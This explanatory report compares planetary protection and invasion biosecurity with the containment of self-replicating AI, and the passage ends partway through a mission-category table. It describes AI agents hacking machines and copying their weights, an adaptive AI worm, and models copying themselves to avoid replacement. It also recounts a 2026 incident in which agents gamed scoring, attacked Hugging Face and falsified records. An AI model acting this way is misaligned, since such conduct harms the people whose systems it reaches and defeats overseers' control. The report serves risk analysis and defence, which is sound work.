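# Planetary Protection and Invasion Biosecurity as Models for Containing Self-Replicating AI

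## What do clean spacecraft, border inspections and self-copying AI have in common?

Planetary protection is the set of rules that limit biological contamination between Earth and other worlds. Under these rules, space agencies clean spacecraft to keep Earth microbes from reaching Mars, and they plan to seal Martian samples in case they contain life. Invasion biosecurity is how countries keep out, detect, contain and remove non-native species that spread and do harm, such as the zebra mussel. Both fields deal with autonomous replicators, meaning anything that makes working copies of itself without human help. An AI system that could copy itself from computer to computer would also be an autonomous replicator.

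For most hazards, the harm depends on how much escapes. If a tank leaks chlorine, a valve that stops 99.9% of the gas removes nearly all the danger. Replicators are different because even a small leak can grow. Suppose the tank holds bacteria that can double every day once they get out. A filter that lets through one cell instead of a thousand delays the outbreak by about ten days, because ten doublings turn one cell into 1,024, but it doesn't make the outbreak any smaller. The better filter is still worth having because it also makes an outbreak less likely, since a lone cell may die before it divides.

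People have worked on this problem in planetary protection since the 1960s and in plant quarantine for longer. Both fields have written standards, inspection methods and records of failure, which is more than anyone yet has for AI.

### Planetary protection

The legal basis for planetary protection is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article IX obliges states to explore other bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and to avoid adverse changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. Specialists call the first problem forward contamination (Earth organisms carried to another world) and the second back contamination (possible extraterrestrial organisms brought to Earth). Article VI makes each state responsible for its private companies as well as its own agencies, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise private missions. According to *Planetary Protection*,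 by Coustenis, Hedman and Doran, 114 countries had ratified the treaty.

Article IX contains no numbers and no test of what counts as harmful. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, supplies both. COSPAR (2026) describes its planetary protection policy as a voluntary standard without legal force, meant to help spacefaring nations comply with the treaty. A panel of scientists and agency representatives reviews new research and recommends changes. The policy sorts missions into five categories by destination and type of flight. Category I covers missions to bodies of no direct interest to the study of life's origins and has no requirements. A Mars lander falls into Category IV and must limit its bioburden, the number of living microbes on board, which engineers usually estimate by counting heat-resistant spores. Category V covers everything that comes back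 to Earth. A mission returning Mars samples must "break the chain of contact", so that only sterilised or contained Martian material reaches Earth or the Moon.

Forward rules protect science, because a stray Earth microbe could ruin the search for Martian life. They mainly cover a limited period, 50 years from launch for Mars and 1,000 years for icy worlds such as Europa. Back rules protect Earth, and COSPAR gives them the highest planetary protection priority in Mars exploration. Containing a self-copying AI looks much more like protecting Earth from returning spacecraft, because it too would protect the place where everyone lives.

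Voluntary guidelines become binding when agencies adopt them. *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) describes how this works at the European Space Agency (ESA). ESA's policy commits its missions to COSPAR's guidelines, a European engineering standard turns the guidelines into requirements, and each project tailors those requirements to its spacecraft. NASA also has its own provisions for robotic missions and a technical standard (NASA, 2026). According to Coustenis and colleagues, COSPAR's panel lets engineers choose the method, and a national or international authority certifies the result.

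### Invasion biosecurity

*One Biosecurity is essential to implement One Health* (Hulme, Dechoum and colleagues, 2025) describes biosecurity as a continuum that runs from intelligence scans before the border, through inspection at the border, to the management of incursions behind it. Plant health is the clearest example because it has its own treaty, the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) of 1951, and many standards under it. The IPPC's *List of adopted International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures (ISPMs)* (2026) contains 48 numbered standards, one of which has been revoked ("phytosanitary" means concerned with plant health).

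Before shipments reach the border, officials analyse which pests could arrive on which goods, and they can require treatment at the source; one standard deals only with the wood in crates and pallets. At the border, officials follow standards for how to inspect shipments and how much of each to sample. Some living plants go to a post-entry quarantine station, where staff isolate them and watch for disease. Inside the country, other standards cover surveillance, pest reporting and eradication programmes.

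Plant inspectors also look for particular pests. Their standards include dozens of diagnostic protocols, each for one pest or group of related pests. A spacecraft team instead counts hardy spores of any species and uses the count as a proxy for all the other organisms on board. Inspectors who rely on the protocols miss pests that nobody has listed, while the usefulness of the spore count depends on how well it represents those other organisms.

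Border biosecurity faces a pressure from trade that planetary protection does not, since a country that inspects fruit has already decided to import it. The preamble to FAO's *International Plant Protection Convention* (1997) recognises that plant-health measures should be technically justified and transparent, and should not serve as disguised restrictions on trade. The legal footing of border biosecurity is firmer than COSPAR's, but also patchier. Hulme and colleagues note that several international agreements underpin the work, including one of the World Trade Organization and a convention on ships' ballast water. *Advancing One Biosecurity to Address the Pandemic Risks of Biological Invasions* (Hulme, 2021) calls the international regulatory environment disjointed and a significant obstacle to action at a global scale.

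### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. Developers feed it large amounts of data and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good enough. The weights are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Others publish the file for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Guarding a building can't contain an open-weight model, because its weights are already public.

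A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it run commands, open web pages, write files, look at the results and go on to the next step. Developers try out agents in a test environment, the closest thing AI has to a quarantine station. It is an isolated computer system that should prevent the agent from affecting anything outside it.

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without help from the people who use them. An ordinary worm follows a fixed method of attack, while an AI worm uses an AI model to decide how to spread. It may carry the model's weights with it, in which case each new computer must be powerful enough to run them. Or it may send requests to a model hosted by someone else, in which case it stops working if the provider closes the account. Both kinds are autonomous replicators, but they call for different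 defences. Since 2023, evaluators have tested AI agents for some of the abilities needed to copy themselves.

### From escape to removal

A replicator that gets out passes through up to four stages, and different people can stop it at each.

| Stage | Plant pest | Microbe and spacecraft | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape: it crosses the boundary | Arrives in a shipment | Reaches Mars alive, or reaches Earth in a sample | Runs, or leaves its weights, on a machine outside its developer's control |
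| Establishment: it sustains itself without new arrivals | Breeds year after year | Divides in a spot warm and wet enough | Copies replace those that defenders shut down |
| Spread: it occupies new territory | Moves to new farms and regions | Wind or water carries it to other habitable spots | Copies reach new networks and countries |
| Removal: people eliminate it or hold it down | Eradication or long-term control | No one has attempted it | Defenders find and delete the copies |

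Plant-health terminology is similar to this scheme and adds a useful distinction. IPPC's *Explanatory document on ISPM 5* (2025), a commentary on the official glossary, distinguishes a pest's entry into a country from its establishment there. An "incursion" falls between the two. It is an isolated, recently detected population that officials expect to survive for the immediate future but do not know to be established. Responding at this stage is usually cheapest, but the stage may be short.

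The commentary also warns that the word "interception" can mislead. Inspectors check only samples, so when they find a pest in one shipment, the same pest is probably entering undetected in related shipments, even though the inspectors may believe they have kept it out. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer monitors only some of its agents' activity and catches one agent copying itself, the catch is evidence that other copying is going undetected.

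Plant-health officials use "containment" for measures taken in and around an infested area after a pest has got in. For spacecraft samples and AI systems, the word more often means holding the thing where it began. Both senses involve keeping a replicator inside a set boundary, which may be a laboratory wall or a line on a map. Eradication means removing every individual or copy from a defined area, not just keeping numbers low.

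### The reproduction number

Whether an escape spreads depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies that one copy produces before it dies or someone removes it. The measure is best known from the study of epidemics, but it carries over easily to biological invasions. Many epidemics are themselves invasions, as *Viewing Emerging Human Infectious Epidemics through the Lens of Invasion Biology* (Vilà, Dunn and colleagues, 2021) argues.

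If N copies escape and R stays constant, the average size of the nth generation after them is N × Rⁿ. At R = 0.5, a thousand escaped copies produce 500 more, those produce 250, and the line dies out after about 2,000 copies, including the first thousand. When R is below 1, the total is N/(1 − R), so at R = 0.9 it would be 10,000. Halving the leak therefore halves the harm, as it does with the chlorine. When R is above 1, the numbers grow until the replicator runs short of room or resources, or until someone pushes R back down. One survivor can rebuild the population only if R exceeds 1.

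R therefore depends on both the replicator and its surroundings. *Rethinking planetary protection* (Brener and Cockell, 2025) makes this point about microbes on other planets. It treats the planets as islands, drawing on island biogeography, the theory of how species colonise and vanish from islands, and compares a microbe's birth rate μ with its death rate λ. A microbe that lives 1/λ days on average and divides μ times a day produces μ/λ new ones, so R is μ/λ in this simple model, and a population can last indefinitely only where births at least keep pace with deaths. COSPAR's rules rest on a similar idea. No known Earth organism replicates below −28°C, so R is zero in colder places.

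Brener and Cockell draw a stronger conclusion about the usual risk calculation, which multiplies a string of probabilities, ending with the probability that an organism will grow at its destination. They argue that growth is a yes-or-no matter, because births there either exceed deaths or they do not. That is right for a large founding population but overstates the case for a single cell. In the same birth-and-death model, a single founder's line dies out with probability 1/R. At R = 2 that is half the time, while the lines of ten independent founders all die out only once in 1,024 trials. Brener and Cockell concede that chance matters when founders are few, but set it aside for simplicity. Anyone designing a containment system can reasonably do the same, since ignoring chance overestimates the risk.

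Defenders have some control over an AI system's R because it depends on how long each copy runs before they shut it down. Suppose each running copy sets up a new one every ten days on average. If defenders find and shut down each copy after five days, R is 0.5 and the outbreak fades. If they take twenty days to shut down copies of the same software, R is 2 and the outbreak grows.

### Earlier attempts to join these fields

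Engineers wrote rules for molecule-sized machines that could build more of themselves well before any existed. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reproduce these guidelines in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* and compare them to the rules biologists had adopted for recombinant DNA. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and a partner institute completed the guidelines around 2000, with Freitas and Merkle's participation. The first development principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment, which means that R outside the factory should be zero.

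The design rules are ways to achieve this. A device might depend on an artificial "vitamin" that no natural environment contains, or replicate only while it receives a broadcast signal. Designers could program in a termination date. They could also encrypt the device's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it completely, leaving no slightly altered version that could evolve. Replicating systems should also produce audit trails, which wouldn't change R but would help people find the copies later.

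These are good ideas, but no one had tested them against a real failure. The vitamin rule works because only the factory stocks the vitamin, whereas many people have the computing hardware an AI model needs. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps "a bit too cautious" but could easily be relaxed with experience, as had happened with recombinant DNA. A 2003 bill in the US House of Representatives called for a study of safeguards that would cover self-replicating nanoscale machines, but the final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. Freitas and Merkle were hopeful, arguing that people have lived with replicators such as horses and bacteria for thousands of years and have managed the risks well. But that history also includes invasive species, so it is less reassuring than they suggest.

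In *Planetary Biosecurity* (2021), the ecologists Ricciardi, Cassey and colleagues proposed that space agencies learn from research on invasive species, and drew three lessons from it. First, risk depends on when and how often organisms arrive, so agencies should intervene at the least secure human activity that carries them. Second, invasions are hard to predict because the outcome depends on the combination of the organism and the environment it enters. Third, early detection matters most, but it fails when nobody can tell alien organisms from native ones. To help with this, Ricciardi suggested in McGill University's *Preventing “Alien” Invasions* (2021) keeping a database of the organisms that live in spacecraft clean rooms, so that scientists could recognise contamination they had caused themselves. Ricciardi also thought it quite unlikely that a live extraterrestrial organism would reach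 Earth and establish itself.

Invasion biologists had taken no part in COSPAR's planning at that time, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Warn of “Alien” Invasions and the Need for Planetary Biosecurity* (2021). A 2025 European Science Foundation review of the risks of bringing Martian samples to Earth, which Stoll summarises, has since recommended that case studies of harmful invasive species inform planners' contamination scenarios. COSPAR's 2026 policy lists the main fields from which its panel draws experts, which include astrobiology, microbiology and space law but not yet invasion biology.

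## Can AI systems already copy themselves and escape?

In experiments, AI systems have copied themselves from one machine to another after researchers told them to and gave them weakly defended machines to copy to. AI agents have also broken out of test environments by accident, without anyone telling them to leave. They reached outside computers by sending commands, as a human hacker does, which does not require the model itself to move.

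Who can stop an escaped AI system depends on how far the escape has gone. When an agent breaks out of its test environment, its model usually still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop it by ending the run. Once a working copy of the weights is on someone else's machine, the developer can't switch it off, although the machine's owner still can. If the copies then replace themselves as fast as people delete them, the population has established itself, and no single person can end it.

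### Testing one skill at a time

An AI system needs several abilities to copy itself, and some early tests scored them separately. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's systems, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there for a long time. They tested five leading models and judged that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly.

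*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. The scoring is generous, because a task counts as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts will pass about half the time. How generous this is depends on whether defenders notice failed attempts. A program that can retry unnoticed needs only one success, but if a single failure sets off an alarm, the success rate per attempt matters more.

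Separate scores for each step also can't show whether a model can complete them all in sequence. A model that succeeded at each of four steps half the time would complete the whole sequence one time in sixteen, if the steps were independent.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the copying itself and reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could make a separate, running copy of themselves without step-by-step instructions. One of these systems, which used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70% of the time, but Air and colleagues note that it already had access to the machine it copied itself to. Another test, *SOCK* (2025), gave eight models a set of copying tasks, and they succeeded in 26 of 40 model-task pairings. *SOCK* counts both copying a file within one computer and the much harder task of copying to a neighbouring computer as self-replication. A high score on the easier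 kind is little evidence of whether a system could spread.

### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety research group, published an experiment that joined the steps into one task. An agent started on one computer and had to break into a second, which ran a web application with a flaw the researchers had planted. It then had to install a model there, along with the software that turns the model into an agent. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

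The agents based on Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which stay on the developers' servers, so they installed the weights of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The Qwen agents copied their own weights.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
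| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen's | 40 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen's | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen's | 127 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen's | 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 26 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
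| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The success rate of the Claude models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Each figure comes from 36 runs, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2–18% and 65–90%, so the rise is far too large to be chance. But the 81% is the rate at which a strong model installed a weaker one, and the weaker model would be worse at the task than the model that installed it. The best rate for models that copied themselves was 33%.

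The last column of the table adds back the runs in which the model refused the task, which Palisade left out because it wanted to measure ability. Refusals matter for estimating how fast a population would grow, because a copy that refuses makes no further copies. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting those runs cuts its success rate from 33% to 15%. Refusals offer limited protection, though, because a person launching a worm could choose a model that rarely refuses, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which never refused in 31 runs.

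Copies could also make further copies. Palisade saved the state of a machine that an agent had taken over, started the new copy there and directed it at another target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, a chain would complete all three steps about once in a thousand tries. With repeated attempts, it can go much further. In a separate demonstration, Palisade gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. Without further human help, it copied itself to the United States, then Finland and then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it.

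### A worm that supplies its own computing power

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an AI worm that needs no hosted model, so no provider can stop it by closing an account. Whenever the worm takes over a computer with a suitable graphics processor (the kind of chip that runs most AI models), it installs an open-weight model there. Copies on weaker machines, such as printers, send their queries to these computers. If defenders shut one down, the others take over its work.

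The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and ran each trial for seven days. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. It produced about five generations of copies in a typical run and seven at most. Growing from one machine to about twenty in a week means doubling roughly every day and a half, although a 33-machine network leaves little room for further growth.

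The worm could also exploit newly disclosed flaws. An ordinary worm carries a fixed list of flaws, so fixing those flaws stops it. This one read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. An organisation that takes a month to install security updates would be exposed for most of that month.

The team could not rely on safeguards inside the machines the worm controlled, because the worm rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts. They adopted the rule that "containment enforcement must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach" and placed four layers of protection outside the virtual machines. One blocked outgoing traffic unless the team had allowed it, and another imitated the internet using only stored files. A third isolated the physical servers, and the last was a cryptographic check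 that kept the worm from running by accident outside the laboratory. This check resembles the broadcast signal in the nanotechnology guidelines, which also makes replication depend on something that exists only in a controlled place.

### Copies on household devices

The Palisade and Toronto experiments both used powerful processors, which are expensive and fairly scarce. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) examines whether cheap devices would also work. Zhou and Freeman, who belong to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, found that a model with 9 billion parameters (weights) could get itself running on 8 of the 9 kinds of hardware they tried.

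They also ran a larger model, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, so each ran part of it. This worked, but the model produced only 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). At that speed, a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes, and an agent may need many such plans to break into one machine.

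*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes another test, this one of spread, in which researchers planted a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and told it to copy itself to the rest. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. When copies left notes for later ones, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations. This resembles biological inheritance, except that the copies passed on useful information without any change to their weights.

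Zhou and Freeman estimated from the past rate of improvement that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They expected a replicator built on small models to spread slowly, doubling every few days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. The 2026 estimate depends on improvement continuing at the same rate, and it is only for when a small model might pass this test, which is easier than spreading in the real world.

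A home experiment illustrates how tight the hardware limit is. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that was already controlling part of the house. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than Saxton could read. It passed six of eight checks, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist and was not on its list of permitted devices. A 4-billion-parameter version would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. Six prompts on one evening prove little, but they illustrate the trade-off. Models that run quickly on the cheapest devices are still prone to simple mistakes, and better ones need more memory or run slowly.

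### How much do the experiments exaggerate?

The most common complaint is that the targets were too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in testing computer defences, said Palisade's environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, made the same complaint about Anthropic's test, in which the target devices required no login. He wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and had still failed to support its headline.

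The researchers accept much of this. Air and colleagues describe each of their targets as easy, with one flaw and no layers of defence. Saxton reports that Zhou and Freeman treat their results as an upper bound because of the missing login. Guan and colleagues ran no defensive software and call the number of vulnerable machines on their network artificial, but they argue that the individual flaws were realistic, since old software and careless settings are common in company networks.

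Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different quantities. The number of new copies that one copy makes is roughly the number of machines it can reach, multiplied by the share that have a usable flaw and by its success rate on those machines. The experiments measured the success rate and fixed the share of vulnerable machines at 100%. If only one machine in a hundred had a flaw that Qwen3.6-27B could use, then at its 33% success rate a copy would have to try about 300 machines to produce one successor. Few office networks are that large, but the internet is far larger. Estimating the real share of vulnerable machines would do more to settle the disagreement than another laboratory demonstration.

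Another objection, raised by experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, is that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. This is a good argument about large models such as Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights take up about 244 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but a weaker one about small models. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did better in Palisade's test and takes up 54 gigabytes at the same precision. A 9-billion-parameter model can shrink to about 5 gigabytes if each parameter takes half a byte, at some loss of quality. A household with a TV box also usually has no one watching its network, whereas a large company may have staff who do.

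Critics also say that the models only followed instructions. Kurtzer noted that Anthropic's researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread, and that the testing software had launched them. This matters a great deal if the worry is that an AI system will decide to copy itself, but much less if the worry is that a criminal will instruct it to.

There is less evidence about what models do without being told. Air and colleagues cite two earlier studies. In one, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. In the other, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that their developers would replace them. Both studies report attempts, which may not have succeeded, in situations researchers had built for the purpose. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence on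 whether agents will cross a boundary uninstructed, because nobody had designed those situations to produce that result.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well they could exploit software flaws, and had meant to isolate each agent from the others. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents that received them looked for ways to cheat.

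On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up a message board in an internal system that the test environments shared, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, joined the work. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could get passing marks on impossible tasks.

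OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board made up at most about 6%. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they expected it to help the group.

So a harmful behaviour spread through a population of agents without any agent needing to copy itself. About ten hours after the board began, a newly launched agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder. The founder passed on a dossier of its research, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Monitoring for copied weights would have missed this kind of transmission.

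The group's size, though, depended on OpenAI. It grew when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and shrank early on 12 July when a large share of the runs ended at about the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. Invasion biologists know this pattern from species that keep arriving at a port but never breed there. New arrivals sustain the population, which declines when they stop coming.

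### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise. According to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attackers, dated from 9 to 13 July, and the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* sets out how long the two companies took to realise they were dealing with the same event.

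| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training at OpenAI start using unsanctioned message boards | METR |
| 26 June | A model first gains administrator access to the shared internal system | METR |
| 8 July | An agent sets up the main message board | METR |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents turn to attacking Hugging Face | METR |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access | METR |
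| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by autonomous AI agents; OpenAI asks whether the attack affected it | Willison |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the attack on its own internal system and starts to investigate | Willison |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and learns that the two incidents are one | Willison |

OpenAI identified the attack on its own system 11 days after the main board was founded and 23 days after the first administrator access. The agents went from a first message to a large-scale attack in less than three days. An 11-day response would be excellent for a plant pest that breeds once a year, but these agents could find one another and organise within hours.

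OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that the guardrails it uses in production, for models that serve customers, would have detected the attack as unsafe, so missing technology does not fully explain the delay. The research setting evidently lacked equivalent protection, even though agents were practising attacks there. OpenAI plans to strengthen the network protections around its research, monitor its agents' written reasoning and run incident response from one place.

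METR's numbers have limits. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and OpenAI set the range of dates. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained records that the agents under investigation had falsified in places. METR saw only small tests of such falsification, but could not rule out larger changes that it had missed. Spacecraft inspectors do not have this problem, because microbes cannot alter inspection records.

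### How often do agents break out?

OpenAI disclosed a separate breakout a day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

Anthropic then published a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model did so and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, a different organisation each time. The blog post *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure* quotes these figures, which amount to about one incident in 47,000 runs. Because there were only three incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000,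 even if the review missed none.

At a rate of one in 47,000 runs, a developer that launches 47,000 agents a week would expect one such incident a week. The rate also assumes that runs fail independently, as each seed in a shipment might have its own small chance of carrying disease. The failures at OpenAI were linked. One agent's message board drew in about 1,200 others, so a single isolation failure affected many runs. For agents that can communicate, counting incidents per batch of runs would be more informative than counting them per run, but it would require recording which runs shared a system.

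### What a lasting population would need

None of these breakouts required a model to install itself on an outside computer. To establish a lasting population, an AI system would have to do that and then keep finding new machines while defenders cleaned up the old ones. Air and colleagues cite a definition METR proposed in 2024, under which a rogue replicator acquires resources and evades shutdown. By that definition, a copy that runs until someone deletes it has escaped but is not a rogue replicator. Zhou and Freeman, quoted by Saxton, wrote of their own experiments and the state of the technology in October 2026, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

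The experiments come closest to showing that such a population is possible, but they don't measure how quickly defenders would remove copies, which is needed to calculate R. Nobody was removing copies in Palisade's test or the Toronto one, and any working replicator will grow in number under those conditions. The worm's population doubled every day and a half, but it would struggle to grow if defenders found each copy within an hour, whereas it could grow substantially if they took 11 days.

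Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network, without the worm, so that other researchers can evaluate defences on it. Running a worm on that network while people try to delete the worm would give the first direct measurement of R for an AI system under realistic pressure.

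## How clean must a spacecraft be before it leaves Earth?

A spacecraft bound for Mars doesn't have to be sterile. An ordinary lander may carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces and 500,000 in all. Spores are the hardy, dormant form that some bacteria take in harsh conditions. These limits go back to a 1960s judgement about how much risk of contaminating Mars was acceptable. Anyone writing a containment standard for AI would also have to turn an acceptable risk into something an inspector can measure, and space agencies have had sixty years to find the weak points in that process.

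### From a tolerated risk to a number of microbes

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman worked out the first limit for a planned series of Mars missions. According to American Scientist's *Infecting Other Worlds* (2001), they wanted a 99.9% chance that the series would characterise any Martian life before contaminating the planet, which left a total risk of 1 in 1,000 across all the missions. After making some educated guesses about Mars and how scientists would search it, they concluded that each lander should have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one living organism. COSPAR adopted that figure in 1964.

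Because the missions share one allowance, the number of flights matters as well as the cleanliness of each spacecraft. If ten landers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, together they would use up the whole allowance of 1 in 1,000.

Neither figure has a strong justification. American Scientist calls the 99.9% arbitrary. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined COSPAR's figure of 1 in 10,000 in *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies* (2012). Its committee found no record in the historical literature of why COSPAR chose that figure, and couldn't come up with a quantitative reason of its own. The committee kept the figure anyway, partly because earlier missions had shown that engineers could meet it.

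An earlier committee had recommended the same limit for Jupiter's moon Europa in 2000, citing COSPAR. American Scientist reports that several committee members, including the chair, later said the number was a compromise between their personal judgements and that they had cited COSPAR to make it look objective. The article proposed a less arbitrary rule, that spacecraft should be much less likely to infect another world than meteorites from Earth already are. But the National Research Council warned that such a rule might make exploring the icy moons impossible.

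Once there is a limit on risk, arithmetic turns it into a number of microbes. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026), in *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework*, give the equation that NASA used for Viking, its pair of Mars landers in the 1970s:

Pc = Σ N₀ × Ps × Pr × Pg

Pc is the probability of contaminating Mars. N₀ is the number of organisms on board before sterilisation, and Ps is the chance that any one of them survives it. Pr is the chance that a survivor gets out of the spacecraft, and Pg is the chance that it then grows. Σ means that engineers add up the results for separate groups of organisms.

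To get a cleanliness limit, engineers divide the tolerated risk by Pr × Pg, the part that cleaning can't change. For illustration, suppose Pr is 1 in 100 and Pg is 1 in a million. Then Pr × Pg is 1 in 100 million, and dividing a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 by that gives a limit of 10,000 organisms surviving sterilisation. If biologists later decide that growth is ten times more likely, the limit drops to 1,000 for the same spacecraft.

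### How NASA sterilised Viking

NASA sealed the Viking spacecraft inside a barrier against microbes and heated the whole assembly to more than 111°C for 35 hours. The barrier then kept new microbes off the hardware.

Heat kills about the same proportion of the surviving microbes in each equal stretch of time. If 90% of the spores die in the first five hours, about 90% of the remainder die in the next five. Microbiologists call the time for each tenfold drop the D-value. Four D-values cut 300,000 spores to 30, and eight cut them to an average of 0.003, which means about a 1 in 300 chance that one is still alive. More baking makes a survivor less likely but never impossible, so the limit for Viking had to be a probability.

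In *Protecting ocean worlds*, Smith and Hendrickson (2022) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory describe the safety margin that NASA now builds into dry-heat treatment. Engineers judge the treatment by its effect on an unusually tough *Bacillus* strain. Its D-values (the time needed to kill 90% of a population at a given temperature) are 20 to 50 times as long as those of the strain that the biomedical industry uses. The hardware has to bake for longer, but most other microbes die well before the treatment ends.

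After Viking, scientists concluded that Mars was much less hospitable to Earth life than they had thought. Because microbes were less likely to grow there, a spacecraft could carry more of them at the same risk. In 1984 NASA proposed a simpler scheme to COSPAR that used mission categories and spore counts. Since then, most Mars lander teams have counted spores instead of calculating a probability.

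### Mission categories and the Mars limits

COSPAR sorts missions into five categories, with stricter requirements as the chance of harmful contamination rises. The examples below are ESA missions that Sinibaldi (2026) reviewed in *Testing the hypothesis* to find out what compliance costs.

| Category | Type of mission | ESA examples | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | To bodies of no direct interest for life's origins | Gaia, Euclid | Show that the craft is unlikely to hit Mars by accident |
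| II | To bodies of interest where contamination is a remote prospect, such as Venus and comets | Venus Express, BepiColombo | Documents, and for some landers a list of organic materials |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and icy worlds | Mars Express, JUICE | Clean-room assembly and a low chance of accidental impact or contamination |
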